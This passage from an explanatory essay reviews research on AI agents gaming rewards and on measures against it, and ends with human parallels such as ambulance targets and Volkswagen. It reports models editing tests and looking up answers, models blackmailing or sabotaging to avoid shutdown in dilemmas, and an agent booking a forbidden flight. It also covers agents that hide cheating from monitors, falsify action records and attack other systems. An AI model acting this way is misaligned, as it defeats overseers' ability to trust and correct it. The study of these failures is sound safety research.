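Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after the initial training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. Models from three other developers showed the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for o3, which relies much more on reinforcement learning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.8 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 4.6 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 3.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had none, but this pair is weaker evidence because Sonnet 4.5 is the later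 model, and Anthropic may have got better at preventing cheating.

Supporters of the rival view can point out that versions of the same starting model ended up with rates that differed by a factor of 23. Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that reinforcement learning is itself a form of optimisation pressure, so more of it led to more gaming, as they predicted. The two sides then disagree about whether developers can use a lot of reinforcement learning and still get an honest model. Thaman found two promising cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic used reinforcement learning on both as part of a broader training programme, and neither exploited a shortcut on the standard tasks.

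On harder versions of the same tasks, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models in the study, to 1.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, 1.2 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and misleading clues but the same shortcuts, and a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The rises for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own, but the pattern across all 13 is unlikely to be chance. Thaman concludes that good training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution stays manageable. A developer who measures a zero rate on easy tasks should therefore not expect zero on hard ones.

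### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Whether a trained disposition can be trusted depends on how it carries over to situations the training did not cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using a failure other than reward hacking. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged a competing AI to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. The researchers attributed this mostly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, whereas the models could use software tools in the dilemmas.

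The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on similar dilemmas. About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1 per cent. In the most efficient examples, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical problem, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These examples matched the 1 per cent result with a twenty-eighth of the data.

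Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test result without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so it could hide the problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The model that learned from giving advice also did better in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that teaching a model reasons moves it some way towards general honesty, which the AI that evaded the laboratory staff lacked.

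They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training tasks that encourage it. They found that the benefits of teaching Claude its principles lasted through further reinforcement learning, though this further training was aimed at making the model harmless.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a harder test. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and their reasons for doing so. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training. On tests of agents, including impossible coding tasks, the model did no better on average than a model trained without the documents or one trained on documents about AIs that behave badly. OpenAI calls these early results, and Anthropic used different documents and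 combined them with other safety training, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Neither study shows that good values survive reinforcement learning that rewards cheating.

Other experiments confirm that training on background documents can change what a model learns later, though not always for the better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a statement of their intended principles. After identical alignment training, two models could adopt different values depending on which statement their documents covered. In the preliminary work *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that merely discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack could raise or lower the amount of hacking.

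Training a model to cheat in minor ways can make it cheat in more serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. Its cheating rate on tasks where cheating required significant harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent. When they trained it to cheat on tasks with no oversight, its rate on tasks where it first had to evade oversight rose from 23 to 50 per cent. This supports the claim that training creates the tendency, but it also means developers can't safely ignore small loopholes in training tasks. The effect may be weaker in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately taught the model to cheat.

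Developers can repair some failures quickly once they have a way to measure them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations that tested the models' behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is strong evidence that training can fix a failure when a good measure of it exists. But the agents improved their methods by trying to raise benchmark scores, so somebody has to notice and measure a kind of gaming before this approach can be used against it.

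### Does the model follow its grader?

A model may behave well because it expects good behaviour to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect this. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, made two copies of a model and gave them opposite beliefs about what the grader would reward.

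In one experiment, the choice was between two equally acceptable ways of writing code, list comprehensions and for-loops. The first copy read invented articles and textbooks implying that the grader rewarded comprehensions while OpenAI's leaders preferred loops. The second copy read the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy wrote comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader wants them − rate when OpenAI's leaders want them

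If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leaders would have a negative gap. It matters that the grader and the leaders disagree, since a model might otherwise write comprehensions just because it had read so much about them.

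Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The grader gap grew from the early versions to the late ones, while the corresponding gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The pattern also appeared in a test that did not involve coding style, where the model had promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool but could not finish the task without one. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

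The researchers checked the method on a model that others had deliberately trained to reward hack. Its average gap on the comprehensions test was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. When the researchers trained models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders, the method usually identified which authority each model favoured.

This is the best direct evidence here that training on scores can produce the wrong kind of agent. But it comes mainly from one training run, and the o3 versions had not had safety training, so it does not show how strongly the finished model followed its grader. It still shows a weakness in using test scores to prove that training has worked, because when graded, a model that seeks the grader's approval may give the same answers as a model with good values.

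### Less gaming or less visible gaming

Developers often add a monitor to training and penalise the hacks it flags. Hu, Ward and colleagues warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that this can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. The exposure formula from Lyu and colleagues shows how. Suppose each training step has 256 answers, and the grader always rewards two kinds of hack. An obvious hack appears in 4 per cent of answers and is rewarded about ten times per step, while a subtle one appears in 0.5 per cent and is rewarded about 1.3 times. If a monitor then cancels the reward for 95 per cent of the obvious hacks but only 10 per cent of the subtle ones, the obvious hack is rewarded about 0.5 times per step and the subtle one about 1.2 times. Detected cheating falls steeply as training shifts towards the hack the monitor usually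 misses.

Hu and colleagues propose a different use for the monitor. When the monitor flags a hack, the model still learns from that attempt, but only in a separate set of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers delete this set after training. In the experiments, deleting it could also prevent hacks that the monitor had missed, possibly because the separate parameters had learned a general habit of cheating and not only the flagged examples. The models still learned the intended task. The researchers have so far tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

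Auditors are also losing some of the evidence that would help them tell honest models from secretive ones. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

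The low rates in Gray Swan's test probably still reflect a real reduction in some kinds of cheating. Deleting another team's file has a visible effect even if the model writes nothing about it, and the company keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. But a model could still recognise that it is being tested, so the rates are better evidence of how models behave in tests than of their motives.

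Written reports of completed work are harder to judge. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose write-ups convinced reviewers that the agents had accomplished something when they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. An audit could easily record such gaming as success, though the essay offers observations from practice rather than a measured rate.

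Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers calls the extreme version "Potemkin work", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress a Russian empress. It expects the problem to be worst in fields such as AI safety research, where a plausible but mistaken conclusion can go unnoticed for a long time. It recommends improving the reward near the end of training and telling models truthfully what earns reward, because a system that seeks a high score should adapt quickly to a better measure. Neither step changes the system's goal. Where people cannot measure good work reliably, the rival view still needs training to produce an agent whose goal is to do the work well.

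## What works against a known exploit: an instruction, a penalty or a block?

Blocks have the best record against known exploits, and the better ones barely hinder honest agents. In one benchmark, closing known loopholes cut exploitation from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs and left task success almost unchanged. Instructions are easier to add and occasionally work just as well, but wording that stops one model may hardly affect another. Penalties depend on detection, so even a very large one does little against an agent that can hide the evidence.

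### Protecting the coding agent's tests

ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al.) tried several measures against cheating on the same agents. Its tests contradict the written task, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate depended on both the measure and the kind of task.

| Measure | Short contest problems | Large software projects |
|---|---|---|
| Loose instruction | 92% | 66% |
| Strict instruction | 1% | 54% |
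| Strict instruction and a way to stop and call a human | – | 9% |
| Strict instruction and hidden tests | – | Near zero |

Every version of the prompt told the agent not to modify the tests. The strict version also told it to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to write code just to pass them. On short problems, the strict version nearly ended GPT-5's cheating, though o3 still cheated in 33 per cent of cases. On large projects, a similar instruction lowered GPT-5's cheating rate by only 12 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1's by five.

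Giving agents a way to stop made much more difference. Normally, an agent that submitted failing code got a failure report and had to try again, which conflicted with the instruction to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by calling for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option gave agents an honest way to finish but did not block cheating. Their performance on ordinary tasks fell relatively little.

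Hiding the tests almost ended the cheating, but it also made agents worse at ordinary tasks, presumably because they could no longer check their work. Making the tests read-only avoided this problem, but it blocked only one of the four ways of cheating, which was editing the tests. How much this block helps depends on the model. On these projects, editing the tests accounted for more than 79 per cent of the Claude models' cheating, while GPT-5 regularly used all four methods.

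### Telling 22 models not to cheat

The largest comparison of instructions is *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security company Dreadnode. It tested 22 models on 23 security puzzles with a hidden string to find, like those in AISI's audit. The agents could search the web, where people had published solutions. One set of runs had no instruction about cheating. A second had a standard instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately, which ruled out looking for the answer online or in the test's own infrastructure. A third had a severe instruction that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

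| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Puzzles solved honestly | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs with web searches for the answer | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs that probed the test's infrastructure | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The researchers audited all 1,518 runs and excluded 23 in which one model had mostly quit without trying, so each column covers about 500 runs.

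Honest solutions became more common with the instructions, probably because some models that would have looked up the answer now had to work it out. But total passes fell from 210 with no instruction to 185 with the severe one, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would wrongly conclude that the instruction had reduced the models' ability.

The drop from 33.0 per cent overstates how well instructions overcome a tendency to cheat. Without an instruction, the models were free to use web search, so some of that "cheating" broke no rule they had been given. The fall from 18.6 to 8.5 per cent is a better test, because both instructions forbade the same general kinds of behaviour. But the severe instruction combined a clearer rule with a threatened penalty, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

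Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that the severe instruction displaced some cheating from web searches to the test's infrastructure. Seven models that had never probed the infrastructure did so under this instruction, but the rise in probing from 15 runs to 20 could easily be chance. There is firmer evidence that web searches fell by 84 per cent while probing did not fall. The probing also does not fit the nearest unblocked strategy very well, because both instructions explicitly forbade it. In seven of the runs under the severe instruction, the model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

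The models responded very differently. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65 per cent of the puzzles with no instruction and on none with the severe one. Eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating, six of them only once. Kouremetis (2026) wrote in a blog summary, also called *Every Model Cheats*, that the instructions had made four models cheat more, but the full paper treats those increases as noise. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per instruction, so a difference of up to four puzzles could be luck.

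Newer models may need less instruction to avoid cheating. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a comparison of 44 model versions, describes lower cheating rates in several model families from July 2026, when Dreadnode published its results, possibly because developers changed their training at about the same time. The researchers noticed the turning point only after seeing the data, so it needs checking against later models.

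### Instructions under pressure

An instruction is easy to follow when it doesn't conflict with the agent's task. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studied cases where the two conflict. In one example, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without booking a flight, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The agent should have explained that no permitted route would arrive in time. Instead, after trying every train, it decided that the urgency justified an exception and chose a flight.

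Across the tests, GPT-4o satisfied 71 per cent of the applicable rules under low pressure and 55 per cent under high pressure. The share of goals it achieved rose from 61 to 69 per cent, because a goal counted as achieved even if the agent broke a rule. Under high pressure, prominent, repeated reminders of the rules did not help GPT-4o, which satisfied 51 per cent of them. It satisfied 53 per cent when asked to check its own plan for violations. Reminders did help a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, whose rate under high pressure rose from 33 to 41 per cent.

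Jiang and Tang preferred to hide the urgent messages and failed attempts from the part of the system that made plans. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, this reduced the fall in rule-keeping from 22 percentage points to 13, but for GPT-4o only from 17 to 15. Under high pressure, Qwen3-32B did better with reminders than with this information hidden. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to their view that redesigning the system is more reliable than instructing it. The models are also old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

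### What a penalty has to outweigh

A penalty is meant to make cheating a bad bargain. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose reward when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more on average, training can favour agents that treat it as an obstacle to get around, and not as evidence of what people want. In symbols, a violation pays when

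v − pL > h

Here v is the reward for finishing the task by breaking the rule, and h is the average reward for an honest attempt. The probability that the monitor catches a violation is p, and L is what the agent loses when it is caught.

Suppose the coding agent earns 1 if the tests pass, honest work succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so h is 0.4, and the penalty is 5. Cheating and honest work earn the same on average when p is (1 − 0.4)/5 = 0.12. If the monitor catches one violation in five, cheating earns 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0 on average, and honest work is better. If it catches only one in ten, cheating earns 0.5 under the same penalty and is the better option. Detection could fall like this because the agent has become better at evading the monitor, which Baum warns can result from more training.

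The formula also helps explain why agents cheat so much on impossible tasks. If honest work can never pass the tests, h is zero and the monitor has to catch more than 20 per cent of violations to deter cheating. If the only penalty is losing the reward, as Dreadnode's severe instruction threatened, L is 1. Cheating then has a higher expected reward than honest work whenever there is any chance of escaping detection, because an agent that is caught gets the same zero reward as one that fails honestly.

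### Why a bigger penalty may not help

The usual answer in economics is to raise the penalty. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) explains that a large enough penalty can make up for rare inspections. People can lose only what they own, which limits the penalties that work on them, but a developer can set an AI's penalty to any number. If the penalty, L, is 50 instead of 5, the monitor needs to catch only 1.2 per cent of violations.

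However, very large penalties also harm honest agents that are wrongly accused. METR's monitor wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of honest runs. At that rate, with a penalty of 50, an honest agent loses an average of 2.3 points per task, far more than the 0.4 it earns. An agent trained this way would do better to refuse every task. Developers can check flags by hand before applying the penalty, but that gives up part of the saving from rare inspections.

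Concealment is a deeper problem. Suppose the agent can erase the evidence of a violation, but doing so lowers its net reward by 0.3, for example because it takes extra work. Cheating and covering it up then yields 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is more than the 0.4 from honest work. The penalty never applies, so raising it only gives the agent more reason to hide what it did.

Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives attempts to conceal it and agents cannot learn in advance which runs will be audited. If agents can erase the evidence, developers have to make cheating less rewarding or concealment harder. One option is to give agents credit for stopping and truthfully reporting that the tests were broken. A credit of 0.8 would beat cheating even with a perfect cover-up. Someone would still have to verify the reports, or agents could earn 0.8 by declaring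 good tests broken.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that even the prospect of an audit can backfire. According to Gans and Holden, many of OpenAI's agents already had the answers they needed but kept attacking other systems, looking for ways to defeat a check they expected on how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's grader performed no such check. Some agents also developed ways of falsifying the record of their actions. One incident can't establish how often this happens, but it fits the case in which expected penalties lead to concealment.

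Detection rates also depend on what the agent does. Zhong and colleagues' AI monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on short problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on large projects. Even 42 per cent would be more than enough in the example with a penalty of 5. But these rates are averages over the cheating that occurred, and training against a monitor favours cheating that the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues point to models that learned to cheat too subtly for an AI judge to notice, or to trick the judge by impersonating it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised agents whose written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention.

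Baum adds that alignment training may not solve this, because an agent that can tell such training from ordinary tasks may learn to obey safety rules only during the training. The analysis shows which behaviour earns more reward, but it doesn't establish which one a model will learn. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3 whose honesty increasingly depended on what they thought the grader rewarded, which is some evidence that real training can have this effect. Baum proposes that under any alternative, more training should make a system safer, which is a demanding standard.

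### When agents see a cheat accepted

Agents that work in teams also respond to what other agents do. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was wrong. The instructions always forbade cheating, and agents could report the error instead. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Part of the effect came from a sentence explaining that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Although the written rule forbade cheating, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when given only that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty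 record and no such sentence.

Vaid compares the accepted label to a social norm, since it indicates what the group tolerates. A simpler explanation is that agents copied a method that worked on a problem with no honest way to pass. Both probably matter. Seeing a working cheat with no author or label raised the number of lone agents who cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, a much smaller effect than an accepted cheat had. But rejecting cheats did not stop agents from copying them. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

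Corrections worked better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when the record showed a teammate's cheat with no label. A warning from one honest teammate reduced this to 12, and warnings from two reduced it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. In another experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Seeing another agent punished therefore deterred some agents, but most still cheated.

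The habit of cheating did not always last. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried a label, one planted cheater raised cheating to 30 per cent within a few rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

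Training also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. This is strong evidence that models need not copy cheats, but it comes from one type of task. Vaid notes that another study found Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result does not establish that Anthropic's models are generally more resistant.

Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, so that a cheat is less likely to get the label that encourages others. The norm would then depend on a technical check that agents cannot see.

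### What blocks cost

Thaman also tested blocks on the 13 models in the Reward Hacking Benchmark. These blocks, which Thaman calls environmental hardening, included restricting which files agents could read, guarding the scoring system and verifying each step. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs. Task success went from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

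Guarding the scoring system and applying stricter checks to submissions removed 41.5 per cent of exploits, and restricting file access removed 36.9 per cent. All the protections together removed 87.7 per cent, and no single one removed more than half, so each seems to have stopped some exploits that the others missed. In one task, o3 had copied answers from a folder meant only for the grader. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task honestly.

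This block did little harm to honest work because no honest solution needed the folder. But programmers use tests to find mistakes, which may be why hiding them reduced the performance of Zhong and colleagues' agents. NIST reports that the company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15 per cent. Some of that fall came from the models losing scores they hadn't earned, but the site also has legitimate uses, so the figure doesn't show how much the block reduced honest performance.

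Thaman's figure of 0.8 per cent for the remaining exploits may be too low. An automatic classifier counted the exploits using rules for six known categories, so it could miss a new kind that also got past the protections. Thaman also expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, unless designers keep improving the tests.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after designers close a loophole. Its auditing system, BenchJack, has a coding agent search a benchmark for flaws and then build an exploit that scores as highly as possible without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them. The agent was looking for exploits and could inspect how each benchmark worked, so these figures show how exploitable the benchmarks were, not how often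 models cheat on them.

A second agent then patched the flaws. Nearly all the patches stopped the original exploit. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new exploits, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. The researchers kept patching and searching on those four. After three rounds, fewer than 10 per cent of tasks were exploitable on each, and on two BenchJack could not exploit any.

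These four benchmarks shared good design features, such as keeping the agent separate from the system that scores it. In some of the others, the agent and the scorer ran in the same place, so the agent could still interfere by another route after a patch closed one. Wang and colleagues argue that such benchmarks need a redesign, not more patches. This is evidence both for and against premise 3, that search finds gaps faster than people close them, because gaps kept appearing in badly designed environments but nearly ran out in well-designed ones.

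A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and a stronger auditor might find one. The main results count the tasks that remained exploitable and don't measure how well honest agents performed after the patches. A patch that rejected every submission would prevent all exploits but make the benchmark useless, so designers need to test each change with honest solutions as well as attacks.

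The case for blocks in these experiments depends on the designers knowing which exploits to look for and controlling the whole environment. A programmer with the same advantages could combine several of the measures. The agent would see some of the tests but be unable to edit them, so it could still check its work. A second, hidden set would decide whether the code was accepted, which would catch most programs that only recognise the visible tests. A clear instruction and a way to call a human would take little extra work, and would give the agent an honest option when the tests are wrong.

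## Do human institutions and company commitments get gamed too?

People game the rules they work under, but the rules often still achieve much of their purpose. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites studies that caught between 7 and 33 per cent of English health organisations gaming their targets, but English ambulances also began to reach emergencies much faster. Company safety commitments have the added weakness that the company can rewrite them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though that November it chose to delay a training run.

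Proponents of the exploitation hypothesis distrust social measures partly because of how people and firms have treated them, so it matters how bad that record is.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

The familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, made a narrower point about monetary policy. As Bevan and Hood report it, a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". Suppose a government notices that prices rise after bank deposits grow, and caps deposits to control inflation. Even if none of them want inflation, lenders and borrowers switch to kinds of credit that the cap doesn't cover, and deposits stop predicting prices.

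The psychologist Donald Campbell added in 1976 that heavy reliance on a number corrupts the work being measured as well as the number. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors for raising pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the test, which made the scores useless as a measure and deprived pupils of the lessons they should have had.

In the 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", the management scholar Steven Kerr describes organisations that reward the behaviour they complain about. Universities hope for good teaching but promote people for research. American soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war was won, but those in Vietnam went home after a fixed tour however the war was going, which gave them a reason to avoid risks. Nobody in these examples needs a loophole, because their organisations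 already reward the behaviour. Kerr recommends changing what gets rewarded, and people who regard gaming as a training defect recommend the same for AI.

### When a bonus does more harm than good

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that changing the reward may not be enough. Suppose a teacher has 40 hours a week to divide between basic skills, which an exam measures, and independent thinking, which nothing measures. Pupils need both, so let the value of the teaching be

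value = √(hours on skills × hours on thinking)

On a flat salary, the teacher doesn't mind how the hours are divided and so follows the school's wishes. An even split gives a value of √(20 × 20) = 20. The school then adds a bonus for exam results. If both kinds of teaching are equally tiring, each hour moved to exam preparation earns a little more for no extra effort, so even a tiny bonus is enough for the teacher to move every hour. The teacher may also work longer, say 44 hours, but the value falls to √(44 × 0) = 0, so in this example the school does best by offering no bonus.

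Real teachers don't respond so completely, since most care about their pupils. The result still holds in a weaker form. The harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the incentives on competing duties should be. Adding measures may not help. As Bevan and Hood summarise the theory, neither a few good measures nor a larger set of poor ones avoids significant distortion.

The flat salary works only if the teacher will do a decent job without a bonus, so the argument relies on the kind of goodwill that is unreliable according to premise 4. But Holmström and Milgrom also considered changing the job itself. An employer can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or restrict the private business that workers may do in office hours. When the job is split, workers can't neglect one task for the other, so splitting it is closer to a hard constraint than to a bonus.

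### The eight-minute ambulance

From 2001 the English government gave each health service organisation, or "trust", zero to three stars a year, based mostly on a few key targets. Newspapers printed the results. Six of the 12 hospital trusts with no stars in the first year lost their chief executives. Ambulance trusts joined the scheme in 2002. Their hardest target was to respond within eight minutes to 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening.

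*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) counted how many of England's 31 ambulance trusts (32 in the first year) met each standard.

| Year | Life-threatening calls: 75% within 8 minutes (key target) | Other calls: 95% within 14 or 19 minutes (minor target) | Other calls: 75% within 8 minutes (no target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
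| 2001–02 | 13 | 18 | 1 |
| 2002–03 | 17 | 13 | 1 |
| 2003–04 | 22 | 11 | 1 |
| 2004–05 | 26 | 7 | 1 |

This is roughly what Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts. Performance rose where the stars depended on it most, slipped on the minor target, and did not change where there was no target. The government replaced the minor target during the last year.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted the same eight-minute target without the public ratings, and their services reached fewer than 60 per cent of these calls in time. When the Welsh service kept missing the target, the target was lowered to 65 per cent in 2004 and 60 per cent in 2005.

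Some of the English improvement was fake. In about a third of trusts, staff had "corrected" response times of over eight minutes to under eight. In accurate records, the number of responses declines gradually as the times get longer, but inspectors found trusts where it jumped just before eight minutes and dropped immediately afterwards. They used the number of calls answered in the eighth minute to predict the number in the ninth, and in most of the suspicious cases the recorded number was far lower than predicted.

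According to Bevan and Hamblin, the worst of these corrections improved a trust's figures by at most 6 per cent, while performance had risen by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Most of the gain therefore looks real, but the 6 per cent estimate covers only altered times. Trusts also decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10 to over 50 per cent. Staff at many trusts alleged that the category was manipulated, though inspectors found hard evidence of this in only one case.

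A trust could also meet the target honestly and still fail the patient. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* explains that the clock stopped when any vehicle arrived, even a motorbike. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment then had a further wait, which the target did not count, for a vehicle that could take them there.

Hospitals did worse things to meet their targets. Some kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff could see them within four hours of entering, because the four-hour limit started only when they came through the door. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which no target covered, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96 per cent of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent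 of patients in a survey said they had.

Bevan and Hood blame an "audit hole", in which trusts supplied the data that determined their own ratings and nobody checked it systematically. Cheating continued even after it was discovered. In 2006 a government audit found six ambulance trusts misrecording their times. Control-room staff at one of them, Wiltshire, had altered nearly 600 times for the most urgent calls, up to three years after inspectors identified the trust as one of the worst offenders.

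A research summary from the London School of Economics, where Bevan works, concludes that targets with sanctions succeed when the measure is accurate and hard to manipulate, and fail when it is only a proxy, as in policing. It counts ambulance response times among the successes. That seems generous after Wiltshire, but ambulance services did worse in the other three countries, which did not use the sanctions. Bevan and Hamblin doubt that a rating would improve anything if nobody had a reason to game it, and they want checks against gaming to be part of the design from the start.

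### A test that the car could recognise

Volkswagen's case is worse, because the rule achieved almost nothing while the cheating lasted. US law already banned devices that switch off a car's emission controls outside the laboratory. Volkswagen's software detected tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on test rollers, and then turned the controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

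The scheme began to fail when researchers at West Virginia University tested the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults, then confessed in September 2015 after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. By then it had been selling the cars in the United States for about seven years.

The penalties ran to billions of dollars, but they could not deter a company that expected to escape detection, just as a large penalty doesn't deter an AI agent that can hide the evidence. The cars also contained real emission controls, which failed because the company's software could turn them down. Regulators changed the test rather than the penalty, and from 2017 the European Union required new models to pass on the road too, where software can't so easily detect that the car is being tested.

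### When a fine replaces a norm

Penalties can also fail without any cheating. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and staff had to wait. Six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about three dollars, for parents more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled. When the centres abolished the fine about three months later, lateness stayed at the higher level.

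Gneezy and Rustichini's "A Fine Is a Price" (2000) found that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres began fining them. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting may have felt they could now pay for the extra time. Alternatively, the fine may have shown them that the consequences were milder than they had feared. Either way, a much larger fine might well have worked, and six centres in one city are a small sample. The study is evidence that one social measure can weaken another, but it doesn't show that people exploit every rule, since these parents broke the norm openly and paid.

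Bevan and Hood feared a similar loss of goodwill in health care. They describe a London hospital trust that twice reported its own failings in heart and lung transplants and suspended the operations itself. If such trusts see others rewarded for manipulated figures, they may learn that honest reporting puts them at a disadvantage. Bevan and Hood thought the available evidence suggested that the star ratings had increased the share of trusts that gamed, though nobody had measured that share properly.

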